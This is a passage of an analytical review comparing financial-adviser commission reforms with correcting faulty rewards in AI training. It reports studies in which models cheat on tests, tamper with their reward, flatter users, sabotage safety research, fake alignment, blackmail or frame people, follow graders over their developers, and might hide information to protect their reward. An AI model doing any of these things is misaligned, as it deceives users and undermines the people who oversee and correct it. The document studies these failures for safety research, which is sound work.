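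Every file in this sample involved an in-house recommendation, so the 75% cannot show whether advice about outside products was better. ASIC made that comparison in an earlier review of how large institutions oversee their advisers, and found more non-compliant advice when the adviser recommended an in-house product. This is reasonable evidence that poor advice was more common when advisers sold in-house products, although advisers who recommend mainly in-house products may also differ from others in training or experience.

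There is much less evidence that the commission ban made the problem worse. ASIC collected its sales data for two periods, July 2014 to February 2015 and January to March 2017. Unlike the British platform data, these include no figures from before the ban, so the institutions may have favoured their own products just as strongly in 2010. The in-house share did not appear to change much between the two periods.

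ASIC's staff noticed better practices among the institutions and their advisers than in its checks before 2013. ASIC had been finding fault with Australian advice since at least 1998, when it ran the first of four "shadow shopping" exercises, and it blamed poor competence and conflicts of interest over both pay and ownership. The 75% therefore probably reflects an old problem that the reform had reduced but not solved. The size of the reduction is unclear because ASIC did not put a figure on the improvement.

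The Royal Commission did not recommend forcing the banks to separate their advice and product businesses, and several banks were already selling parts of those businesses. It did recommend ending the old commissions that the 2013 ban had left in place, and allowing advisers to charge an ongoing fee only if the client, old or new, renews it each year. Parliament adopted both recommendations, and the renewal rule took effect in July 2021. In Britain, an adviser can keep charging an ongoing fee until the client cancels it.

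## How correcting a reward acts on a trained AI model

Correcting a faulty reward does not change a trained AI model until its developers train it again, whereas an adviser can respond to the end of commission as soon as they see their next client. The developers' original mistake is still much like a badly designed pay scheme.

### Incomplete contracts and faulty rewards

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue for the comparison in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018). A complete contract would state what an agent earns for every action in every situation, so that the agent always did best by serving the employer. Economists have long accepted that people can rarely write one, because nobody can foresee every situation, drafting is expensive, and courts cannot verify some of the things that matter.

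Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that AI developers face the same obstacles when they choose a reward, and call faulty rewards "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". In one of their examples, OpenAI rewarded a model with points in a boat-racing game. The model learned to score highly by circling the targets that gave points, without finishing the race.

They also note that people sometimes leave a contract incomplete on purpose, because they expect to renegotiate when they know more. An AI developer who plans to revise the reward is doing something similar. British regulation also developed in steps, banning commission in 2012 and contingent charging for pension transfers in 2020.

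The comparison with commission is weaker in one respect, because the provider that set the commission got the sales it wanted, at the client's expense, whereas a developer who sets a faulty reward usually doesn't get the behavior they wanted. A closer match is the firm in Inderst and Ottaviani's model that pays its own agents by the sale because it cannot observe their advice.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield themselves note another difference between employees and AI models. Employees have aims of their own, so an employer has to pay them to pursue the employer's, whereas an AI model's goal comes from its designer and in principle should match the designer's. But if the reward differs from what people value, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield still expect a conflict in which the model does well by its reward and people lose out. Their argument treats the model as an agent that pursues its reward,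 which not everyone accepts.

### Pay expected now and rewards given earlier

In reinforcement learning, the kind of training that uses rewards, a grader scores the model's answers. The grader may be a person, a program or another model.

The essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent", and objects to describing it as what a trained model wants. A model rewarded for picking up rubbish may become good at recognising rubbish and putting it away without representing the reward.

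The adviser in the three-product example counted the expected commission again for each client. A model that has learned to flatter can flatter without any such calculation, which makes it more like the adviser who sincerely overrated product B.

Developers can also instruct a model to be frank, and this may work immediately if the model is good at following instructions. But the instruction doesn't change the model's parameters, so the flattery may return when someone removes the instruction.

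### A model with two actions

Suppose a chatbot can respond to a user's work with either flattery or a frank assessment, and let *p* be the chance that it flatters. A single number in the model, its preference for flattery, determines *p*. When that number is zero, *p* is 50%, and each increase of one multiplies the odds of flattery by about 2.7.

In a standard form of reinforcement learning, a flattering answer raises this preference by (1 − *p*) times the reward for flattery. A frank answer lowers it by *p* times the reward for frankness. The model flatters with probability *p* and is frank with probability 1 − *p*, so the average push towards flattery is

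*p*(1 − *p*) × (reward for flattery − reward for frankness).

If flattery earns a reward of 1 and frankness earns 0, the push is positive and the model flatters more and more often. Suppose it flatters 99% of the time when the developers notice. If they only remove the incentive, so that both answers earn the same reward, the difference in brackets is zero and so is the average push. Apart from random drift, the model will keep flattering 99% of the time, however long the training lasts.

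To undo the habit, the developers have to reverse the incentive. The table shows how the preference changes if the reward for frankness is now 1 higher than the reward for flattery and each update moves the preference by a tenth of the push.

| Chance of flattery at the start | Average push towards frankness | Updates until flattery falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.09 | About 130 |
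| 99% | About 0.01 | About 1,100 |
| 99.9% | About 0.001 | About 10,000 |

A settled habit is slow to undo because the model rarely produces the alternative for the grader to reward. A model that flatters 99.9% of the time gives one frank answer in every thousand. Penalising flattery instead of rewarding frankness is no faster on average, because each penalty moves the model's preference by only a thousandth of the penalty's size.

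The end of the process is slow for the same reason. Once flattery is down to 10%, it takes about another 950 updates to reach 1%, because the grader now has few flattering answers to mark down. A developer who stops when flattery looks rare will leave some of it in the model.

Many developers train models with methods that compare several answers to the same question. If a model that flatters 99% of the time gives eight answers, there is a 92% chance that all eight flatter, leaving no non-flattering answer to compare them with. Some of these methods partly make up for this by magnifying the differences that do appear.

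Developers can also increase the reward for frankness, or train the model directly on a frank answer that someone else has written instead of waiting for it to produce one. In the two-action model, such an example lowers the preference for flattery by *p*, or 0.99 for the model that flatters 99% of the time. That is 100 times the average change from the new reward. The table therefore shows slow change because the model learns from its own attempts, and retraining by other methods may be much faster.

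### Why traits spread without a reward of their own

A real model has far more than one adjustable number, and flattery may accompany something else that earns a reward. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) call this hitchhiking in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*. They show that when the likelihood of a model's outputs changes, the change in a trait's average level equals the covariance between the trait and the change in likelihood. Covariance measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. This formula, the Price equation, also describes how natural selection changes a trait from one generation to the next.

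For a trait that an answer either has or lacks, the covariance is again *p*(1 − *p*) times a difference, in this case the average growth in likelihood of answers with the trait minus that of answers without it. If 90% of answers are flattering and an update makes every frank answer 10% more likely, frank answers rise from 10% to 11% of the total and flattering ones fall to 89%.

To test the formula on a small language model, Soubki and colleagues gave it multiple-choice arithmetic problems, each with an answer supposedly suggested by another person. They rewarded only correct answers, whether or not they matched the suggestion, and varied how often the suggestion was right. If a model can solve half the problems on its own, copying suggestions that are right 90% of the time earns more reward than working the problems out, so a reward for accuracy can strengthen sycophancy. Copying earns less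 than working them out when only 10% of the suggestions are right.

The formula closely tracked the measured changes in sycophancy. This confirms that the researchers could estimate its terms from samples, but it is weak evidence about what causes sycophancy, because the formula uses the updated model's own probabilities and is true by definition. The formula also implies that a trait that appears in no answer cannot become more common, even if it would earn a high reward. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* concludes that what a model tries during training determines which of its behaviors are scored for reward.

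In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research introduce Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for identifying which features of training make a trait spread. It quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that developers can look for and change those responsible for a misaligned trait. It predicts that, with a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work on many kinds of task, such as working out what the grader will reward.

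### Situations that retraining leaves out

Retraining directly corrects a model only in the situations used in the retraining. Suppose the chatbot flatters users about their essays and their business plans, 99% of the time in each case, and the developers retrain it on essays until it flatters users about them only 1% of the time. How often it then flatters users about business plans depends on how the model generalises, meaning how far a change learned in one setting carries over to another.

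Flattery about business plans falls to 50% if half the change in preference carries over, but only to about 97.5% if a tenth does. Developers who tested the model only on essays would see the same success in both cases.

This is persistent bias, though it can look like displacement because the bad conduct disappears from one place and remains in another. An adviser who goes on selling insurance after a ban on investment commission still earns commission on the insurance, whereas the chatbot gets no reward for flattering people about their business plans.

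In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained two models on programming tasks that they could pass by cheating, and the models then also cheated on tasks with a different structure. A correction might spread as widely, but the experiment did not test one. It could also spread less widely if the model behaves differently when it detects a grader. Puria (2026) speculates in the forum post *Puria's Shortform* that models' tendency to follow automated graders to the letter may be partly confined to tasks that appear to have one. A correction learned from such a grader might be confined in the same way. That possibility gives developers a reason to test a retrained model on tasks that do not resemble its training.

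### A narrow habit or a search for reward

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) recall an experiment in which a model earned a reward for collecting a coin in a game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the model learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. If the designers moved the coin to the left, the model would still run right.

A different model might have learned to find out what its grader rewards and then do that. The two models would respond differently to a corrected reward, as shown here for a chatbot whose developers used to reward flattery and now reward frankness.

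| | Has a habit of flattering | Seeks whatever the grader rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | Keeps flattering | Keeps flattering unless it learns that the grader has changed |
| During retraining | Changes slowly if the habit is strong | Can change quickly once it works out the new rule |
| In situations outside the retraining | Changes as far as the correction carries over | Does what it expects a grader to reward there |

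The reward-seeking model is much more like a paid adviser. It may respond to news of a new rule, and it is also prone to displacement. If the new grader rewards length as well as frankness, this model may start padding its answers, just as the adviser in the three-product example moved from B to the own-brand fund C. Retraining may even strengthen the model's reward-seeking, because reward-seeking now produces the frank answers.

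Good behaviour is weak evidence that a correction has worked. Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) notes that a reward-seeker and a model that pursues the intended goal behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues trained models on invented documents that described the grader as wanting one thing and another authority, such as the users, as wanting something else. A reward-seeker should side with the grader. Changing only the model's beliefs about the grader would be less informative, because a model that followed the grader might have inferred that users wanted the same thing and be trying to help them.

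In one training run of OpenAI's model o3, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones did. But vigji (2026) repeated the test on an open model, Olmo 3, in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* and did not find the effect. It is therefore unsafe to assume that reinforcement learning always or never produces reward-seekers.

*Physics of RL* uses a simplified mathematical model to work out when training might favour reward-seeking. On each task, the AI model can earn a high score by using a local trick or by reasoning about the grader. On a single task, training can favour reasoning about the grader if it works better from the start or improves faster with practice. On 100 different tasks, the AI model practises each local trick on only one of them, while practice at reasoning about the grader can carry over to the rest. Greater variety then favours reward-seeking, provided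 that reasoning about the grader gives an advantage on average and carries over at least as well as the tricks do.

The post calls some of its own assumptions unrealistic. For instance, it assumes that getting better at a task through the local trick does not improve the model's performance when it reasons about the grader. If the prediction is nevertheless right, developers face a trade-off in retraining on many kinds of task, which directly corrects the model's behaviour in more situations but may also favour a model that behaves well only because it expects a grader to reward it.

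Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also raised the possibility that a more advanced model might predict that people will rewrite its reward and withhold information from them to protect the original. An ordinary habit of flattery would give a model no reason to do this.

### Replacing advisers and restoring models

An adviser can read a new rule and change the next recommendation, or decide to leave the profession. New advisers who never took commission can also replace existing ones, though the Canadian data suggest this would be slow.

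Unlike regulators, AI developers can save copies of a model during training and return to one from before the faulty reward. Suppose the saved copy flatters 10% of the time and the current model 99%. Equal rewards for answers that flatter and answers that don't would leave the current model at 99% and the saved copy at about 10%. Removing the incentive would therefore keep flattery from rising again, provided the developers also restore the earlier model.

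Developers who go back to an earlier copy of a model lose whatever else the model learned in the meantime. If they introduced the faulty reward early in a long training run, they may have to repeat most of the run to recover the useful skills. The earlier copy may also have flattered people already, since a model can pick up tendencies from the text it learned from before any reinforcement learning. *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, a post by Geodesic, a research group that studies how such starting tendencies affect later training, describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics, which would allow a small early lead to grow. An earlier copy that flattered a little too often could then become a persistent flatterer again if the new reward still favoured flattery even slightly.

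When developers succeed in correcting a model, they can give the corrected version to every user at once, whereas a regulator has to change the conduct of thousands of separate advisers. A failed correction also reaches every user, because they all rely on the same model rather than on advisers with different habits.

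## Experiments on AI models whose reward was corrected

To see how well a correction works, researchers would ideally train a model on a faulty reward until it misbehaves, correct the reward, continue training, and keep measuring the old behaviour. Few experiments include every step. Researchers often teach the misconduct through example answers (supervised fine-tuning) instead of a reward, and sometimes they add good training without removing the bad.

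*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison and colleagues, 2024) came fairly close to testing whether correcting a model's reward changes its behavior. The study trained language models on a series of tasks that they could game, at first through flattery, and some of the models went on to tamper with their own reward. Retraining the models not to game the early tasks made this tampering rarer but did not end it, so the correction carried over only partly to behavior it had not covered.

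### Repaired in chat but not in agent tasks

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models on programming tasks that they could pass by cheating. According to Jose and Stastny's *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), the models that learned to cheat went on to sabotage safety research, reason about harmful goals and pretend to share their developers' aims. Researchers call this spread from one narrow kind of misconduct to many others emergent misalignment.

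MacDiarmid and colleagues then gave the models ordinary safety training, which rewards good answers to chat-like prompts. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional misalignment* that this removed the misconduct from tests that resembled chat, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model acted as an agent, using tools to carry out a task. For example, a model that had misbehaved in 20% of such agent tests might still misbehave in 14%.

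Dubiński and colleagues looked for a similar pattern in GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. They fine-tuned it on code with undisclosed security flaws, which made it give harmful or deceptive answers to unrelated questions. They then fine-tuned it on up to 10,000 helpful and harmless chat answers. They trained other versions on a mix of the good and bad examples. They asked the models questions such as how to make money quickly, with and without an instruction to format the answer as Python code.

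| Training of GPT-4o | Misaligned answers without the coding instruction | Misaligned answers with it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code mixed with 80% good answers | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% insecure code mixed with 10% good answers | Under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Insecure code alone, then 10,000 good answers | Near zero | 0.41% |

Some misalignment survived the later good training. The coding instruction made it about ten times as common, but the rate was still only 0.41%, or about one answer in 240. The mixed training left far more misalignment, because the model learned to behave well except when a question looked like a coding task. The comparison is rough because the versions saw different amounts of data. However, it suggests that if developers correct the reward on most tasks but overlook a few, the model could pass ordinary tests and misbehave on tasks like the ones they missed.

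### More cheating from honest answers

Correcting the labels on a model's answers may not be enough if the reasoning behind those answers is still bad. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems and the tests its code had to pass. One test in each problem was wrong, so the model could pass them all only by writing a special case for the wrong one. They told the model to pass the tests even if it had to do this, and it cheated 28% of the time.

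The researchers kept only honest solutions, 146 in all, and checked many of them by hand. They then trained the model on these solutions without the instruction that had encouraged cheating. After this training, the model cheated more on new problems of the same kind than it had before. When the researchers left the instruction in place during training, the same kind of honest solutions reduced cheating.

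The likely cause is the reasoning the model wrote before its code. In half of the honest solutions, the reasoning mentioned the tests, and in 32% it included an intention to pass them. In one, the model noticed that a test was wrong and considered writing a special case, but wrote the correct function. Training on that answer rewards thinking about how to get round the test as well as writing the correct function.

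The effect depended on how often a model cheated before the training. The same solutions increased cheating in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which started with high rates. Presumably those two already reasoned about special cases, so the honest code affected them more than the reasoning did. Even so, every model cheated more after this training than after ordinary training on honest solutions.

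Azarbal and colleagues tested only this task and a multiple-choice version of it, and they think the effect is almost certainly not why leading models cheat today. They also did not train a model on the code alone, which would have shown how much the reasoning mattered. Still, the result is a reason to be wary of graders that check only the final answer, because they would approve of an adviser who works out the commission on every fund before recommending the right one.

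### Recovery after about 120 examples

Other models have recovered quickly. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) began by confirming that a bad reward can cause broad misconduct. They trained OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini with graders that rewarded insecure code or incorrect advice on topics such as car maintenance. In many cases, the model began to give malicious or unethical answers to unrelated questions.

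One experiment tested repair on a version of GPT-4o that had been fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of insecure code. Training it further on about 120 examples of secure code reduced the share of misaligned answers to 0.1%, a single ambiguous case. A similar amount of correct health advice reduced the share to 0.5%, even though the advice had nothing to do with programming.

Repair may have been this easy because the model had not learned many separate kinds of misconduct. Wang and colleagues found a pattern of activity in GPT-4o that affects misaligned behavior in general. When they strengthened it, the original model gave misaligned answers, and when they weakened it, the misaligned models behaved better. The same pattern appears when the model processes quotations from morally dubious characters. The researchers suggest that training on bad code or advice makes a model more likely to act like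 such a character. If so, a few good examples on almost any subject could make it stop acting that way.

Training the model on health advice, a subject unrelated to code, nearly eliminated its broad misconduct but did less to correct its habit of writing insecure code, though both had the same origin. After this training, the model still wrote insecure code more often than the version trained on secure code.

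These findings conflict less with those of MacDiarmid and colleagues than they appear to. In both studies, models recovered in chat. Wang and colleagues' main test consisted of 44 chat prompts, so it could not have detected misconduct that occurs only in agent tasks. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour had not returned to their original levels after 180 training steps. The model that Wang and colleagues repaired had also learned its misconduct from examples, whereas MacDiarmid and colleagues' models had learned to cheat through trial and error.

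*Countdown-Code* (2026) comes closer to correcting the reward itself. The researchers started with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that had learned to cheat during fine-tuning. During reinforcement learning, they subtracted a penalty from its reward whenever they detected cheating. As they increased the penalty, cheating also fell, but did not disappear, on two programming benchmarks outside the training, from 38% to 15% on one and from 14% to 3% on the other. On the original task, filtering the cheating examples out of the fine-tuning data kept cheating near zero from the start.

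### Inoculation prompting

Developers who cannot fully correct a reward may still be able to limit what a model learns from it. In inoculation prompting, they tell the model to misbehave during training, then remove the instruction before anyone uses the model.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, and it learned both habits. When they put the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before each training problem, the model learned to use capitals but still replied in English.

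Tan and colleagues prefer the explanation that the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising. Suppose a model answers a maths problem in Spanish 1% of the time, but 95% of the time when the instruction asks for Spanish. Training has to change the model a great deal to make a Spanish answer likely without the instruction, but only a little with it, because the answer is already likely. For the same reason, rewarding flattery in the two-action chatbot changes its behaviour little once flattery is nearly certain.

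Two findings support this account. In the insecure-code experiment, an instruction that mentioned subtle errors in the code prevented broader misalignment, while a similarly worded one that left them out did not. In another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) found that instructions worked better if they produced more of the bad behaviour before training.

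The instruction can also be general. Tan and colleagues greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets by telling the model during training that it was a malicious, evil assistant. The model still learned the narrow behaviour in the data, such as writing insecure code. They suggest that the instruction already accounts for the apparent malice in the examples, so training does not have to make the model more malicious in general. This loosely parallels Chen and Gesche's theory of self-image, since an adviser whose employer openly orders them to sell an expensive bond could later stop selling it without having to think they had been corrupt.

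Inoculation, which means telling a model during training that cheating is acceptable, reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiments with reinforcement learning. Anthropic has begun using it to train its Claude models. Jose and Stastny reproduced the benefit in the open model Llama-3.3-70B, using 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong. By the end of training, the models cheated nearly every time, but the inoculated ones behaved about as well in other tests as models that had never learned to cheat.

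However, a replication by Golechha and colleagues, which Jose and Stastny cite, found no measurable benefit from inoculation in the models it tested. In *Countdown-Code*, inoculation nearly eliminated cheating once the researchers removed the instruction, but it reduced the model's ability to solve the problems honestly more than penalties did.

Jose and Stastny also tried to inoculate a model before rewarding it for cheating, by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that described cheating on tests as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The documents seemed to work at first, because the model spoke favourably of cheating and defended this view in debate. But after it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than a model that had never seen the documents. Training runs with the documents ended with misalignment scores between 0.37 and 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared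 with 0.25 to 0.36 without them. A model's stated view of cheating is therefore a poor guide to how learning to cheat will affect it.

Inoculation can also leave a model that behaves badly when given the instruction used in training. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on data that included 90 answers matching Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when the questions had the same format as those answers. They trained ten inoculated models with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character, and most of these almost never gave their name as Hitler without the instruction. Restoring the instruction raised the rate to nearly 100%. Some of the models also gave their name as Hitler when instructed to "Never adopt any unexpected characters".

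The problem was smaller when training resembled normal reinforcement learning. In an experiment that trained GPT-4.1 on false answers to trivia questions, restoring the instruction led to misaligned answers 21.6% of the time when another model had written the training answers and 11.6% when GPT-4.1 had written them. Including the reasoning behind the answers also reduced the problem in DeepSeek-V3.1. This may partly explain why inoculation worked so well for MacDiarmid and colleagues, whose models learned from their own answers and reasoning.

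### Teaching reasons

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to improve the behaviour of Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model. The model could advance its goals in fictional tests by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime, and it did so 22% of the time on average. The researchers fine-tuned copies of the model on different kinds of good examples.

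| Further training | Amount of data | Misconduct in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Resisting very similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Resisting them and explaining the ethical reasons | About 30 million tokens | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advising users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The first set of examples helped surprisingly little, given that they all showed the model doing the right thing in situations much like the tests. To get better examples, Kutasov and colleagues told the model to be open about its reasoning and respect society's rules while it wrote its answers, then removed this instruction before training. Azarbal and colleagues had used the opposite kind of instruction, one that encouraged cheating. In both experiments, training on answers with equally acceptable outcomes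 had different effects depending on the reasoning that came with them.

The model trained on advice provides the best evidence that good training can carry over to situations unlike the training examples. In those examples, a user faces the dilemma and the model only talks to them, whereas in the tests the model has to act. This model also did best in a broader assessment of misbehaviour. Training on situations similar to the tests improved the test scores but did not improve behaviour as much elsewhere, so developers who relied on those scores would have overestimated how well the correction worked.

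Training on a large set of documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave, combined with stories about AIs behaving well, also reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues added descriptions of tools to ordinary chat training, and behaviour in the agent tests improved faster even though the tools were of no use for the users' requests. If the variety of training prompts matters this much, safety training that included tools might also have removed more of the misconduct that MacDiarmid and colleagues found in agent tasks.

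But Kutasov and colleagues were not correcting a faulty reward. They concluded that Claude misbehaved mainly because its safety training had included almost no agent tasks, not because any reward had encouraged blackmail. Their results show how far the effects of good training can spread, but are weaker evidence of how hard it is to remove behavior a model has learned from a reward. The researchers do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat when its reward encourages cheating.

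Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, first trained gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, to avoid harm, be honest and never game an evaluation. They then rewarded it for breaking these rules by answering harmful requests that they had rewritten as maths problems.

After 60 training steps, the models with the earlier good training gave harmful answers to 60% of new requests of this kind, compared with 82% for the original model. After 120 steps, they differed little. Continuing to reward following the rules on some other prompts slowed the change, but the rate of harmful answers still reached 65%. The good training also did not stop the models from learning to cheat on programming tasks.

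Before giving a harmful answer, the models with the earlier training argued 92% of the time that the rules did not apply, for instance because a home-made knife was "just a small weapon". The original model did this before 34% of its harmful answers. Advisers in *Bribing the Self* also gave more biased advice when they could justify it. However, a model's written reasoning may not cause its answer.

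Khursheed and colleagues compared versions of the rules with and without reasons and found little difference. This is limited evidence against teaching reasons, because the only substantive reason they tried was that good conduct would serve American interests. A model might hold on longer to a better reason for not helping people make weapons. The experiment does show that a new reward can overcome good habits about as readily as bad ones. Some good conduct survived on tasks unlike the new training. For example, models that had learned to cheat at programming still cheated less than the original model on short written tasks.

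### When the model finds another fault

Even if a correction removes the old misconduct, the model may learn another behaviour that its reward still favours. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, using scores from a reward model. A reward model is a second model that rates answers in place of a person. Reward models often give long answers higher scores, so the researchers subtracted 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens.

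The penalty made the model's answers shorter, as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Neither its confidence nor its accuracy on these questions changed when the researchers trained it without the penalty, so the penalty must have caused both changes. This is displacement, as when the adviser moved from the bond that lost its commission to the own-brand fund.

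Lamparth and colleagues examined 30 published methods for correcting biases in a model's reward and found that none came with enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias rather than moved it elsewhere. Developers often check a corrected reward on a fixed collection of answers, but Lamparth and colleagues prove that no such check can tell whether a bias was removed or moved. To find out, developers have to train a model on the corrected reward and check what else has changed, just as a regulator has to look beyond the products covered by a ban.

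Correcting several faults at once may not stop a model from exploiting its reward. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), the researchers collected examples of the tricks that a model had used to raise its score, then retrained the reward model to prefer good answers that did not use them. When they trained a model on the new scores, its reward kept rising, but its results on a separate benchmark rose at first and then fell, and most of the tricks it used were new. Penalising only the cheating that developers can detect may also leave a model that cheats in ways they cannot detect, as happened in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026).

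Cheating can also return if honest work earns too little reward. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes small models that stopped cheating during training, solved problems honestly for a time, and then resumed cheating, which the reward still allowed. With easier problems, Phi-4-mini stayed honest, but Llama-3.2-3B, which solved fewer of them, still relapsed. Both models relapsed sooner when the researchers limited how many correct solutions could count towards each training step. Developers who have closed only some loopholes may therefore need to give a model tasks it can solve.

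### How much of the old training remains

*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) changes the reward partway through. Its simulated learners are much simpler than a language model. For the first 2,000 rounds, the simulation rewarded them only for completing tasks. For the next 20,000, they could also learn proper conduct from humans in the simulation. At the end, two of the learners still broke the rules about 10% of the time.

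The old environment had supplied 2,000 of 22,000 rounds, or 9% of the learners' experience. A 10% violation rate is therefore about what one would expect from a learner that weights all its experience equally. One of the two learners did keep training on stored experience. A language model retrained only on new data has no such store, so it may lose the old behaviour faster. But developers who reuse old training data could preserve the behaviour they are trying to remove, much as happened when Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with good answers.

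It is unclear how much harder a habit is to remove when a model has had it for longer. To find out, researchers could train copies of the same model on a faulty reward for different lengths of time and then give every copy the same correction. They would also need to test the copies on tasks left out of the correction, because a long-standing habit might disappear on the retraining tasks but persist on others.

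### Models that follow the grader

Apollo Research measured reward-seeking in an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3, both from a run without safety training. Some copies of each version learned from invented documents that the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. Other copies learned that the grader rewarded honesty, while the leaders preferred finishing the task at any cost. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to be honest and breaking it to complete a programming task.

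| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward completion | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

When the grader and OpenAI's leaders disagreed, the late version mostly did what the grader wanted, regardless of which of them wanted honesty. Rewarding a model for cheating can have a similar effect. In tests of coding style, beliefs about the grader shifted the choices of gpt-oss-120b, another OpenAI model, by an average of 33 percentage points, and those of a version that had learned to cheat by 86 points. These tests mostly involved programming, so the models might pay less attention to a grader in ordinary conversation.

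The late version of o3 could change its behaviour sharply without being rewarded for the new behaviour, as an adviser can on hearing that commission has ended. Retraining such a model on a wider range of tasks may not help, because it can earn a high reward on each new task by working out what the grader will reward. Apollo Research also cites preliminary evidence that alignment training generalises less well when a model is more aware of its graders. Developers checking whether a correction has worked on such a model would have to test how it behaves when it expects the grader to reward the old behaviour again.

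## AI assistants in use after their rewards were changed

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. The update included a new reward based on users' ratings. The model became so flattering that users complained, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Here the faulty reward affected a product that people relied on for advice, rather than a model in a controlled retraining experiment.

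### The GPT-4o update

In early May, OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been restraining sycophancy, according to a passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*.

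This can happen without anyone meaning to reward flattery, for example if developers combine a main score that favours frank answers with a user-preference score that favours flattering ones.

| Answer | Main score | User rating | Combined score if ratings count for 25% | Combined score if ratings count for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Flattering | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

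When the developers raise the weight on ratings from 25% to 50%, training starts to favour flattery, although neither of the original scores has changed.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A user who is told that their business plan is brilliant may press thumbs-up long before the business fails. OpenAI planned to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead. That should help when users eventually discover the mistake, but many of the steelworkers who gave up guaranteed pensions trusted their advisers and did not complain for years.

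According to the article *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, OpenAI told its testers to focus on tone and style, without explicitly asking them to look for sycophancy. Some of them thought the model seemed slightly "off", but OpenAI released it because of good results from A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new version.

Those A/B tests were a poor check for this fault because OpenAI judged them partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback it had added to the reward. A model that had learned to win approval by flattering people would tend to get good ratings. An advisory firm would make the same mistake if it paid its advisers based on client satisfaction and then used client satisfaction to judge their advice.

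OpenAI restored the earlier version of GPT-4o, which took 24 hours according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy*. This replaced the sycophantic version instead of correcting it, as if a bank had dismissed a bad adviser and rehired the previous one. The episode is good evidence that a change in reward can quickly make a model sycophantic, but it does not show whether correcting the reward would have stopped that version from flattering users.

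The earlier version may have been under the same influence. OpenAI's first account describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a normal part of how the company teaches its models. GPT-4o had also been through five major updates by then (Willison, 2025), so it had no single original behaviour to return to.

### Sycophancy in later models

GPT-5 followed in August 2025. In its system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model, OpenAI reported significant advances in minimising sycophancy. GPT-5 was another new model, so this improvement is also weak evidence of how easily a sycophantic model can recover.

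Researchers can measure sycophancy by asking a model questions with and without the user's opinion and counting how often the opinion changes the answer. They can also have a second model rate whole conversations. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, describe a study by Conlon and Schwardmann in which Claude Sonnet 4 rated a chatbot's agreement and its flattery on separate nine-point scales. Separate scales are useful because a chatbot can agree with a user's bad plan without flattering the user.

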